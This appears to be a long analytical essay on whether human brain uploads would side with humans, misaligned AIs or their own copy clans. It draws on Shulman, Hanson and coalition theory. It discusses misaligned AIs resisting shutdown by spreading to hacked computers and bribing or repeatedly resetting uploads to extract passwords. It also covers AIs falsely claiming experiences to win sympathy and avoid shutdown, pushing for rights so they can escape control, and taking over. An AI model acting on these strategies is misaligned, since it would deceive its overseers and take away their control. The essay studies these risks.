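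Power is a more serious problem for the descent argument, because the plans that rely on loyal uploads would give them a lot of it. *3. Uploading* predicts that a superhuman version of a very moral person could still become a micromanaging autocrat. Uploads would also be in danger from one another, since someone who had raised her IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against a Stalin who had raised his to 10,000. The essay notes that historical autocrats may be a biased sample, and they surely are, since most worked hard to become autocrats. Choosing people who don't want power might therefore help, though very few such people have ever held enough of it to show what they would do.

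The essay's remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. This is little help to anyone who hopes that uploads will help produce an aligned AI in the first place. Such people would have to limit the uploads instead, by keeping them near human speed, forbidding them to enhance themselves, and dividing authority among copies of many different people. Each limit would also make the uploads less useful against AIs.

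### Trusting a person or trusting a program

The 2026 memo rejects the premise that a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. It argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and that by the time uploads exist, developers will have spent far more effort designing, aligning and testing AIs. Even a perfect copy of an honest person might not stay honest in an upload's strange circumstances. Biological humans with AI tools could also do the supervising instead, and nobody would have to die to be uploaded.

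In ordinary times this is probably right. An upload's internal workings would be very hard to interpret, because it would consist of billions of simulated neurons in an arrangement that nobody designed. But a fifty-year-old who volunteers to be uploaded has a long history. Her colleagues know whether she takes bribes, for example, and no developer can offer that kind of record for a newly trained AI.

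The comparison changes once the conflict has begun. Misaligned AIs would be fighting humans only if their design and testing had failed or been skipped, and people would then have good reason to doubt other AIs that had passed the same tests. An upload whose motives came from a different source would be worth having even if she were less reliable on average than a well-made AI, because she probably wouldn't share the AIs' fault. But she would still need hardware that the misaligned AIs couldn't reach.

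### One daughter and eight billion strangers

A faithful copy of a mother has a strong reason to protect her child, but the descent argument is weaker when applied to protecting biological humanity as a whole. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, use a list of ten basic values from psychology that distinguishes "benevolence", concern for people one sees often, from "universalism", concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Many humans are high in benevolence and low in universalism, and their copies would be the same.

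Copying can also change what a wish is about. Wyeth calls values "indexical" when they refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting to solve mathematical problems oneself rather than just have them solved. When a copy thinks "I want to survive", "I" refers to the copy. "My daughter" still refers to the same woman, so that attachment survives copying, but "my own kind" might now refer to a different group. A person who felt loyal to humanity because she was human could find, once uploaded, that the people most like her were other uploads.

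Copying also creates more uploads without adding to the people they love. A thousand copies of a nurse with one daughter would all love the same daughter. If a million uploads descended from 1,000 scanned people, each close to 30 others, the uploads would have personal ties to at most 30,000 biological humans, or about one in every 270,000 people now alive. Wyeth is content with this sort of arrangement, denies that general "human values" exist, and advocates aligning each system with one person. People without personal ties to any upload might be less content.

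How far family ties would lead an upload to side with humans depends on what the AIs threaten. If they would kill everyone, an uploaded nurse can't save her daughter without helping to save everyone else. If they only want to take control, her daughter still needs hospitals, food and neighbours, so the nurse has some reason to defend the society that provides them. But misaligned AIs could offer to spare particular people. If an AI promised to keep the nurse's daughter safe in exchange for administrator passwords, the more she loved her daughter, the more tempted she would be to betray other humans.

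Some people would be harder to bribe. Wyeth grants that a copy of an extreme altruist, whose values hardly refer to herself, might be roughly aligned with many people she had never met. Such altruists are rare, so a population of uploads would contain many of them only if somebody had chosen them.

### Whom to scan first

Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first person to upload to deciding what sort of god people want. They assume that the emulation would at first be indistinguishable from the donor and would inevitably become superintelligent, so the donor's flaws would carry over to a superintelligence. They want a donor who is high in benevolence and universalism, with little appetite for power, a long record of contentment and an aversion to conflict. The donor should also be a competent researcher and should not be chosen by popular election.

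An aversion to conflict would make an upload less likely to attack humans, but also less likely to defend them. An upload assigned to monitor AIs might let a suspicious action pass to avoid a confrontation. Humans in a conflict with AIs would want an upload who was slow to start a fight but stubborn once in one, which is hard to measure with a questionnaire.

The paper bases its selection procedure on earlier cases in which institutions chose a few people for something new. Candidates would be volunteers, as the first American astronauts were, and would be between 21 and 65. A long training period would let the researchers get to know them and give them a chance to back out. Staff and their families could not be candidates, partly because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA for a similar reason.

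But a committee can choose only from the people who volunteer, and a procedure that kills its subjects will attract an unusual group. A commenter on the davidad dialogue expected any volunteer to be deeply atypical and potentially "a dangerous fanatic". Others compared such volunteers to astronauts and to the 31 climbers said to have died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top. The first commenter replied that astronauts get to go home afterwards. Another reader suggested recruiting people who were about to die anyway. They would have much less to lose, so volunteering wouldn't be a sign of fanaticism, although the upper age limit would exclude many of them.

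Surveys give some reason to worry about who would volunteer for uploading. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found in *The dark path to eternal life* that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval of mind uploading. They take this to support the concern that antisocial people could adopt the technology disproportionately. But people who approve of uploading may not agree to undergo it, so the result only hints at who would volunteer. Fear of death also predicts approval, according to earlier research summarised by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, while religious belief may predict disapproval. People who uploaded because they dreaded dying would be especially easy to threaten with deletion.

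Scanning many different people would limit the damage from one bad choice of whom to scan, but only if nobody then made thousands of copies of one person. Employers would be tempted to copy whoever worked hardest, who might not be the person who cares most about strangers.

If AIs ran the scanners, they might also choose whom to scan. A misaligned AI that needed human help could pass over contented, universalist researchers and look for lonely people with no living relatives, whose closest friend was already an AI.

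## The case that uploads would side with AIs because they live as AIs do

The argument that uploads would side with AIs starts from their shared dependence on hardware and on whoever controls it. An uploaded nurse may love her biological daughter, but she would stop thinking if the power failed, and so would the AIs in the next rack. A drought that closed a cooling plant, or a law that let owners wipe idle programs, would threaten the nurse and the AIs but hardly affect her daughter.

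Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, groups uploads and AGIs together as "digital minds", meaning minds that run on computers. Either could test changes to its own thinking on thousands of copies of itself and delete the failures. Hardware is the main limit on how many digital minds there can be, as food and medicine are limits for humans. A cap on chip production would therefore limit the numbers of both uploads and AIs.

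Uploads could side with AIs out of shared interest even if they disliked them. For example, they could join AIs in opposing a ban on large data centres, just as rival airlines lobby together against a fuel tax.

But running on the same chips can't be enough to put two minds on the same side. An AI that did what people wanted would also need those chips, yet it would let people switch it off. A mind has a reason to resist shutdown only if its aims require it to keep running. Most long-term aims do, since a deleted program can't pursue them. Misaligned AIs would probably have such aims, and uploads would too, because most people want to go on living. The argument therefore applies to uploads and only those AIs that want to keep running, which are also the AIs humans would have most reason to fear.

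### Cutting the power

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, that gives some idea of how officials might approach a shutdown. In four runs, players acted as senior US national security officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

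The players wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

The exercise included no uploads, so suppose that twenty of them, including the nurse, share a data centre with thousands of copies of a misaligned AI. The AI has stopped the pumps that supply water to a nearby city, where the nurse's daughter lives. Officials can cut power to the building tonight.

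How much the nurse loses depends on how they carry out the shutdown. If the operators save her current state first and the storage survives, the shutdown is more like a general anaesthetic than a death. She loses some calendar time and notices nothing until somebody restarts her. If the power goes out without warning, she loses everything since her last backup. If officials destroy the building and she has no backup elsewhere, they kill her.

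Some emergency measures would be far worse for uploads than others. A 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer examines three that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach:

- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which comes from a nuclear explosion far above the ground and damages electronics, could wreck both the nurse's hardware and the grid that powers it.
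- A global internet shutdown would leave her running but unable to call her daughter.
- Specialised AI sent to hunt the rogue one might leave her unharmed, provided it could tell her apart from its target.

Going by self-interest alone, she has to compare the chance that humans would restart her after a successful shutdown with the chance that the AIs would keep her running if they won. If she puts these at 80% and 30%, she should want humans to cut the power, even before she considers her daughter. But wiping an infected machine is ordinary security practice. If officials announced that they would erase all storage in the building, her chance of a restart would fall almost to zero, and self-interest would favor siding with the AIs.

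Humans could do a lot about this in advance by keeping backups offline, giving uploads a separate building and power supply, and publishing a commitment to restart them. A misaligned AI would want the opposite, with its copies scattered among the uploads so that nobody could attack one without hitting the other. Officials would struggle to tell which machines were which because they would depend on the owners and operators for information. Smith and colleagues' players recognised the same dependence for any affected network.

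The AIs might also have less to fear from the shutdown than the uploads did. Sotala estimates that a mind needing 10¹³ calculations a second could put 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers, assuming computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and no more skill than the best malware writers had then. Together, those copies would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Running one upload at normal speed would take at least 10¹⁸, according to the range Sotala quotes, so the hacked computers together couldn't do it.

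These figures are old and very rough, and today's most capable AIs need hardware that no household owns. Still, a compact enough AI could survive the loss of every large data centre, while the nurse could not. It might even decide to provoke a shutdown if the blackout would hurt humans more than it hurt the AI.

### One class of digital minds

Humans could also lose control without any attack, if uploads and human-like AIs became a single political class. Digital minds would then be divided by what they want, whatever their origin. Some might be content to be property and to be switched off, while others might want to own themselves, choose their work and refuse deletion.

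Uploads would belong to the second group from the start, because the people they came from did. AIs could join them in several ways. Customers might pay for companions with a will of their own because they find the others unconvincing. Developers might decide that building contented servants is degrading. Training AIs to pursue long, difficult goals might also produce a desire for independence as a by-product.

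Suppose people came to believe that these minds could be harmed, and voluntarily gave them rights. A court might start this before any legislature had debated it, by ruling that existing law already covered some digital minds, and the ruling could be hard to undo. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, they could soon outnumber human voters. Humans might still own powerful, contented AIs, but those AIs couldn't vote because they would be property, so owning them wouldn't restore the human majority.

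The economic route is less certain, because wages as low as those Hanson predicts would leave digital workers little to save. Attempts to unionize would fail if an employer could run a copy that didn't want to join. Some digital minds might get rich anyway by owning shares, scarce hardware or the rights to their own personalities.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources. That could give them stronger moral claims to land, energy and state aid, even on most ethical views that don't aim to maximise total happiness. Uploads in such a majority might therefore conclude, even with completely human values, that human bodies are a wasteful way to produce good lives. If giving a small group of people decent lives cost a trillion dollars, some otherwise kind voters might prefer to let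 the group humanely die out.

Other human values could lead uploads to protect biological humans. Uploads might look after them as people look after their grandparents, or preserve them as people preserve rare animals. They might also respect the humans' older laws and property, and a very rich digital society might hardly notice the cost. The two groups could also live under separate governments, with humans keeping Earth and digital minds taking the rest of space. But the savings from doing without humans could outweigh each of these reasons.

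That efficiency argument can also be used against uploads. If AIs can live well on much less hardware than an emulated brain needs, an upload who argued that humans should make way for minds that use fewer resources would also be giving AIs a reason to replace her.

Legal standing also divides uploads from AIs. Sotala points out that the law might treat an upload as the same person as before, whereas a company-owned AI would accumulate property for the company. Uploads might therefore win recognition without AIs, and could lose it by campaigning alongside them. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become conscious* warns that giving AIs rights would be like giving them "the keys to the castle". A government that shared this fear might refuse rights to all digital minds, including uploads.

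AIs have more to gain from an alliance than uploads do. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* observes that protecting some digital minds would give unprotected AIs an incentive to campaign for the same protections, and that AIs could exploit badly designed protections to gain power or escape control. A misaligned AI might therefore campaign sincerely for uploads' rights as a first step towards its own. Uploads would have much less reason to support AIs' rights in return, unless humans refused to distinguish uploads from AIs, which could create the alliance that humans feared.

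### Machines first, uploads later

Experts seem to expect AIs to start this political argument long before any upload can take part. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers, other academics and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than Sotala did, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 50% chance that one will have been created by 2050, and a 65% chance by 2100.

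Participants gave a median estimate of 88% that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences, against 70% for machine-learning systems. But when they divided their probability among the candidates for the first digital mind, machine learning got a median of 50% and brain simulation only 15%. Several cited the poor record of past brain-simulation projects and the money going into machine learning.

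Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast conditions ten years after its arrival. The median participant gave an 80% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently demand legal protection from harm, and a 70% chance that at least 10,000 would demand civil rights such as self-ownership or the vote. They expected about half of human citizens to support basic protection by then, and 30% to support civil rights.

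Ten thousand is a low threshold if there are billions of digital minds, as many participants thought there might be. Some participants suggested that developers would train systems not to make such demands, or that some digital minds wouldn't care about being switched off. Minds that didn't care would lack the interest that is supposed to unite them with uploads.

Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The forecasts also cover only what AIs would ask for, and don't address whom uploads would support. They are mainly useful here for suggesting what uploads might find when they arrive. If thousands of AIs had already campaigned for years, the first lawyers to represent uploads might rely on cases that AIs had won.

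Humans might also distrust her because AIs had deceived them. The median participant expected 14% of socially interactive AIs without experiences to falsely and systematically claim to have them. Participants suggested that misaligned systems might do this to win sympathy or avoid shutdown. A human official who had heard such claims from AIs might not believe the nurse when she begged for a backup.

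### Employers who want robots

Bryan Caplan has another reason for thinking the difference between uploads and AIs would be modest. He argues on Econlib that people would choose "robot-like humans to emulate", and that talk of uploads' love lives and religion is therefore silly. An employer with a million candidates could pick someone who never complained and copy her indefinitely.

Caplan finds this reassuring because he expects biological humans to stay in charge of business and politics if ems are psychologically robot-like. He expects human-like ems, however, to do terrible things to humans, because they would soon develop a separate identity and social network. He therefore sees the most human uploads as the most dangerous, which is almost the reverse of the argument from descent.

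His selection argument is plausible for a labour market, but it does little to show that uploads would side with the AIs. An upload that employers had picked because it didn't mind being deleted would have less reason than the nurse to resist a shutdown. If employers got better at finding such people, fewer uploads would share the AIs' interest in survival.

Docility is reassuring only while humans give the orders. If misaligned AIs took over the firms and data centres, a docile workforce of uploads might carry on working for the new managers, helping the AIs without sharing any cause with them.

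### Same building, different chips

Digital minds share an interest in infrastructure but compete for chips. Every mind in a data centre benefits when the grid stays on, the cooling water flows and the network stays connected. However, a chip that is running the emulated nurse can't run an AI at the same moment.

Schons estimates that an upload would need 20,000 GPUs, so the twenty uploads in the threatened building would take up 400,000. While officials are threatening to cut the power, the uploads and the AI both want it to stay on. Once the threat has passed, the AI could run more copies of itself if the uploads were gone. How badly uploads would do in that competition depends on how much hardware each kind of mind needs, but the conflict exists as long as uploads need any.

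Uploads and AIs also share some interests in legal standing and compete over others. A rule against deleting any mind without a hearing would protect both groups, and protecting one would not reduce the other's protection. But if ten million copies of an AI gained the vote, the nurse's vote would count for very little, and the new majority could decide how to allocate hardware. Uploads and AIs might campaign together for a right to exist and then split over whether each copy should get a vote.

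More chips would ease the rivalry. When factories add hardware faster than anyone can use it, uploads and AIs can both expand, and they share a strong interest in building more. A war with humans would probably worsen the rivalry by damaging power lines and chip factories, leaving both groups to compete for what remained. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents worried that even in peacetime a rapid increase in digital minds could leave too little computing power, energy and space for either humans or digital minds to flourish.

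The common cause between uploads and AIs therefore lasts about as long as humans can turn off the power. An upload who helped AIs remove that threat would then face a more powerful rival for her hardware, and the humans who might have protected her could no longer do so.

### What an AI could offer

A misaligned AI might want uploads for their legal personhood, since an upload who still counted as a person could own a company or sign a lease on its behalf. The upload might also have passwords, and relatives who would take her calls. Officials would also find it harder to cut power to a building where twenty uploads were pleading for their lives than to one that held only rogue software. The AI probably wouldn't need uploads for their labour if it could do the same work on fewer chips.

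These advantages matter mostly while the AI is still trying to win. Afterwards it wouldn't need a court's permission or a daughter's trust, but the uploads would still be using 400,000 GPUs. The AI would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed them.

The AI might still keep the promise because it would give up so little by doing so. If it went on to control a trillion GPUs, twenty uploads would use less than one part in a million of them, and even a weak preference for keeping its word could be enough. But an AI that always wanted more computing power would gain a little by reclaiming even those GPUs. The uploads would need to know which kind of AI they were dealing with, and its own developers had presumably failed to find that out despite having full access to it.

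If there were several powerful AIs, reputation could give each a reason to keep its promises to uploads, because one that betrayed its allies would find it harder to recruit others. Uploads could also ask for chips and a power station under their own control before they agreed to help. These would protect them better than a promise, but only for as long as they could defend the site.

An AI that already ran the uploads' hardware might coerce or trick them instead of making promises. It could save the nurse's state and offer her daughter's safety in exchange for a password. If she refused, it could restore the saved copy and try a threat or a lie, repeating this until one version of her agreed. She would remember only the final conversation and wouldn't know how many times she had refused. Salamon suggested that human operators could test uploads from a saved state in much the same way. The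 AI couldn't reset uploads on machines it had no access to, so they would be much harder to recruit.

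## The case that uploads would act for themselves

An uploaded nurse who distrusted both officials and AIs might still trust her own copies. If a few million copies acted together, they would have their own interests and perhaps the means to defend them.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members are willing to die for the group. He calls these groups superorganisms, biologists' term for colonies of social insects such as ants. The paper is a short theoretical sketch with no data or formal model. Like Hanson, Shulman assumes that uploads have become cheap enough to replace human workers in almost every job. He has said elsewhere that uploads probably won't come first, and that the paper is about what would follow if they did.

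### Why a copy would trust a copy

People who want to trust strangers have to guess at each one's motives separately. Trusting copies of an upload takes much less work, because every copy started from the same saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties, so a single investigation covers them all.

Suppose a copy clan needs 10,000 treasurers. It starts several hundred copies of one woman from the same saved state, offers some of them bribes in staged situations, threatens others, and monitors the emulation software while they decide. If none of them steals, the clan has good reason to trust 10,000 more copies from that state, at least in circumstances like those it tested. A bank hiring 10,000 different people would have to investigate each of them.

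Identical motives aren't enough for trust, though. Two copies of a thief would each want to keep the money for himself. To trust one another, copies also have to care about each other, or about some shared aim, more than about their own survival.

Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that would lead them to behave this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Somebody who agreed with Parfit might not mind if operators deleted her this evening and restarted her from last night's backup, because to her it would be like forgetting a drunken party.

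In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, a machine that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. As Shulman notes, the question covers only a person's successors, not copies who exist alongside her. Someone who says in a survey that she would survive might also still refuse to be deleted.

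Other uploads might accept deletion even though they regarded it as death. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even an upload who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, since otherwise they might fight over whatever she leaves them. Before she is copied, she could agree to training that strengthens this loyalty.

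### What deletion buys

The contract lawyer in Hanson's essay might do her best work at ten in the morning, when she is rested and not yet bored. Her operators could save her in that state, run a new rested copy for each contract, and delete the copy after the review to free the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this method could multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, the operators could save her again after she had read the file, then divide the remaining work among copies of that version.

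A lawyer who badly wanted to live would try to escape this arrangement, and her employer would have to pay to guard her. A group whose members consent to deletion avoids that cost.

Experiments on training could bring even larger gains, because the gains accumulate. A clan could teach a million copies in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them better at their work. Some improvements would work only on the brain the clan was copied from, so rival clans couldn't use them.

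Loyal copies could also protect such inventions without going to court. If an improved lawyer copied herself as often as she could, legal fees would fall to the cost of hardware and nobody would recover the cost of the experiments. Patents might prevent that, but employers would be very tempted to pirate copies of her, since labour would be most of their costs. A superorganism's members could limit how many copies they made, like a cartel in which nobody cheats.

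Small advantages matter a lot when wages barely cover the cost of staying running. Suppose independent lawyers earn $20,000 a year and spend all of it on hardware. A clan that gets 20% more work out of the same chips can pay up to $24,000 for them. Once it bids up the rent, the independents can't afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to dominate an unregulated market. This wouldn't require persuading uploads to sacrifice themselves, because those who were unwilling would run out of money.

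Governments could forbid all this, but Shulman doubts the bans would last. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that didn't. This argument depends heavily on Hanson's growth forecast. If Caplan is right and growth stays close to today's rate, a country could give up 20% of its output for years without falling fatally behind.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. A 90% chance of death deters ordinary people. But a superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies as it built new hardware with the spoils of war, so its members would see the losses as little different from everyday deletion.

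The example works only if the backups and some way of making chips survive the retaliation. A superorganism would have good reason to keep the peace if its enemies could destroy the only factories able to make its chips. But biological humans have no backups, so they would have far more to lose than the clan in any such confrontation.

### Soldiers who wake up loyal

Dictatorships have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Those soldiers had lived among the people they were supposed to shoot, and may have had doubts for months. A superorganism could prevent such doubts by replacing every soldier, after a short period of duty, with a fresh copy of the same saved state that had no memory of the crowd.

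Shulman expects that one saved state, copied billions of times, could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy for every other resident of the country. Their employers could use the copies to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, limit how many copies anyone made or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. They could also use them to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

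These copies would make it easier to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to defeat any challenge to its rule. A singleton run by one clan could override human values without hating humans, because it would impose the aims of one scanned person, as modified by any experiments the clan had done on her. Its treatment of biological humans might depend on whether she was fond of them or thought they used too much land.

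Shulman also sees dangers in having no singleton. Suppose an alteration makes uploads more productive but also more likely to go mad or change their values. A clan that refuses it may fall behind and lose its hardware, so other clans adopt it, and then adopt the next such alteration. After many rounds, the uploads might have no happiness or sense of humour left. Superorganisms therefore increase the risk of a bad world government while reducing the risk of endless competition. Shulman suggests that humans might do best to choose and train the first uploads carefully, so that any superorganisms that form later start from benevolent people.

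### Inspectors who forget

The same resetting could help rivals keep their promises. If two countries wanted to ban a dangerous technology but didn't trust each other, each would have to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, where they could also spy.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of copies from each country's governing superorganism. Each team would run inside a program that protected its members from tampering and whose code anyone could read. Every member could check the incoming sensor data and would have an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide coded information in them. Operators would regularly return the team to its saved state, erasing whatever it had learned about the host's defences, so the host could let it inspect nearly everything. Shulman thinks that enough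 agreements of this kind could join many superorganisms into a singleton by consent.

Biological humans couldn't serve on these teams, because nobody can erase their memories of what they saw. They would have to send uploads or AIs they trusted instead. Misaligned AIs could serve, since their operators can copy and reset them too. Uploads and AIs might therefore find it easier to make binding agreements with each other than with humans. But if the AIs ran the data centre, the uploads would have to trust them to run the published program and not an altered version, which would be a serious obstacle.

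### Hanson's reply

Shulman's paper drew little comment at first. *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Hanson kept writing about upload economics without mentioning the paper, and a commenter accused him of "Individualism Bias". Hanson (2011) then answered the paper at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*.

Hanson accepts that copies of one em would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. He also expects employers to train one em intensively for a range of tasks and then fill all those jobs with her copies. But he doesn't think this would lead to much more cooperation at larger scales. He observes that, in nature and in human organisations, small units share values much more fully than big ones. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a species, for example, and a team shares more than a nation. He thinks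 sharing values more widely might be worthwhile, but that it would only make organisations somewhat larger than today's, not large enough for one to control the whole world.

Hanson and Shulman disagree about how much more effort it takes to keep a clan's copies loyal as the clan grows. Under Shulman's scheme, a clan does most of the work once, when it tests the saved state, and the billionth copy is then as loyal as the tenth. Hanson expects the parts of any large system to develop different values as they adapt to their own circumstances. Finding and correcting these differences could take a great deal of resources. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that a clan could install in every mind with almost no effort, and he doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a mind.

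That doubt seems well founded for an emulated brain, since nobody knows how to find a person's values among billions of neurons. Shulman's method avoids this problem by copying the entire person, but it sacrifices learning. Suppose one copy of the lawyer spends five years on shipping contracts and another spends them on patents. Each becomes much better at her speciality than the original was, and there may be no way to merge them into one lawyer who knows both subjects. A clan that allows only brief copies of one master can't have such specialists, and Hanson thinks it would innovate much less as a result.

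A reader of Hanson's post suggested a way around this. The members of a superorganism could disagree about nearly everything, as long as they all put obeying its command structure above their own lives. The shipping expert and the patent expert could then keep their years of experience. But resetting them would erase that experience, so the clan would have to keep checking their loyalty, which is the expense Hanson has in mind.

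Hanson also argues that most of the gains Shulman describes don't require devotion. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for hardware. He says farmers have long lived under similar terms, since they starved if their land didn't yield enough. Ems would need property law anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort.

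Hanson's argument is stronger than Shulman's when applied to the economy. Firms need people who learn on the job, and a company staffed entirely by lawyers who are regularly reset to the same saved state would struggle when the law changed. His objection is much weaker against Shulman's police and inspectors. A guard doesn't need to invent anything, and her employers may prefer her to forget most of what she sees. A superorganism could therefore be second-rate at research and still be very good at holding power. Hanson's historical examples also all involve creatures that nobody could copy or reset, so they may not be a good guide to uploads.

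Shulman's weakest assumption is probably that testing would reveal disloyalty. An upload who suspects that a bribe is staged will refuse it, but behave differently when offered a real one. If the test misses this, every copy of that upload will have the same hidden disloyalty.

If Shulman is right about the largest clans, that would also weaken Hanson's case for peace. A superorganism that could police its members and make its own treaties would have much less need of the courts it shared with humans, so humans would be relying on a legal system that the most powerful uploads could do without.

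### When hardware is easy to steal

A clan could not act for itself for long if others could take its computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger seems to depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if thieves can easily take that time.

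A clan of uploads that captured a data centre could fill it with copies of its best hacker that afternoon and use them to attack the next one, whereas an army that captures a town has to wait years for the children there to become soldiers. If the clan started with 1,000 machines and doubled its holdings every week, it would have more than a million after ten weeks. It could use malware to erase the enemy uploads running on captured machines and leave the chips intact for its own use.

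Under those conditions, even a clan that wanted peace might strike first for fear that someone else would. Its neighbours would struggle to tell whether it was studying security flaws to fix them or to exploit them. A superorganism's members, like the forgetful monitors, could all fall for the same trick.

*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, is about a paper that includes a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins". A participant adds that if highly competent AIs came before uploads, the AIs could probably hack or enslave the uploads fairly easily. Since AIs are likely to arrive first, uploads may have more to fear from them than from rival clans.

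Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Some of that advantage is already gone, because computers have become far more powerful since 2014. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more uploads at the start. If those scans came from many people, one clan would find it harder to dominate the others.

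The paper's advice on secrecy depends on the same question about security. Publishing the research and software should make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run uploads secure, but it could make emulation more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure, presumably because thieves would know how to run whatever they stole. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness because they find some reason to think that defenders can keep computers secure.

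### Picking a partner

Even if uploads could act together and protect their machines, they would probably still be weaker than the AIs, so they would need an ally. The sociologists Theodore Caplow (1956) and William Gamson (1961) proposed theories to predict which two members of a group of three would join forces against the third. Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978) calls both theories classical and restates them in a more general mathematical form.

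Gamson assumed that partners expect to divide their winnings in proportion to the strength each contributes. Everybody therefore wants the weakest partner who can still make the alliance win.

In an invented example, AIs hold 5 units of power, uploads hold 4 and humans hold 2, and any alliance with more than half of the 11 units wins everything. No party can win alone, but any two can win together.

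| Alliance | Combined power | AIs get | Uploads get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs and uploads | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 4/9 (44%) | nothing |
| AIs and humans | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | nothing | 2/7 (29%) |
| Uploads and humans | 6 | nothing | 4/6 (67%) | 2/6 (33%) |

Uploads do better allied with humans than with AIs, and humans do slightly better allied with uploads than with AIs. AIs would also prefer to ally with humans, but humans turn them down, so uploads and humans ally. In game theory terms, this alliance is in the core, meaning that no other winning group would make all its members better off. The result does not rest on affection for daughters or a shared dependence on electricity.

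Under Caplow's theory, humans have less reason to choose uploads. He assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker one. Uploads would still rather ally with humans, whom they could control, than with AIs, which would control them. Humans would be the weaker partner in either alliance, so they have no preference, and the AIs might win them over.

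The uploads' choice also depends on who is strongest. If humans held 5 units of strength, AIs 4 and uploads 2, the uploads would get a 2/6 share by allying with AIs but only 2/7 by allying with humans. They would therefore side with AIs, who would also prefer them to humans. In this model, humans are more likely to gain uploads as allies when humans look weak. If a clan copied itself so successfully that uploads became the strongest party, humans and AIs might combine against them.

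If AIs instead hold 7 of the 10 units, uploads 2 and humans 1, the AIs have a majority on their own, and it makes no difference which side the uploads take. The real shares may well be closer to these, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes emulations as unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

Even with the original shares, the result depends on everybody accepting a proportional split. Humans would get 33% by siding with uploads and 29% by siding with AIs. The AIs could offer humans 40% and keep 60%, more than they would get with uploads. The uploads could then offer humans 45%, and the AIs could respond by offering the uploads 60%. If the parties can divide the winnings however they like, the bidding never has to stop, because whoever is left out can always make one of the others a better offer. Trust might then decide the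 outcome, and an upload who still phoned her daughter every Sunday would find it easier to persuade humans to agree.

The parties also have to keep their bargain once they have won. After uploads and humans defeated the AIs, the uploads would hold 4 units against the humans' 2 and could take the humans' third as well. Humans who had helped the AIs would be even worse off, with 2 units against the AIs' 5, and uploads who had helped the AIs would have 4 against 5. If the stronger partner always betrays the weaker, uploads should ally only with humans, and humans shouldn't help anybody win outright. Humans would be safest while all three parties survived, since any two could stop the third.

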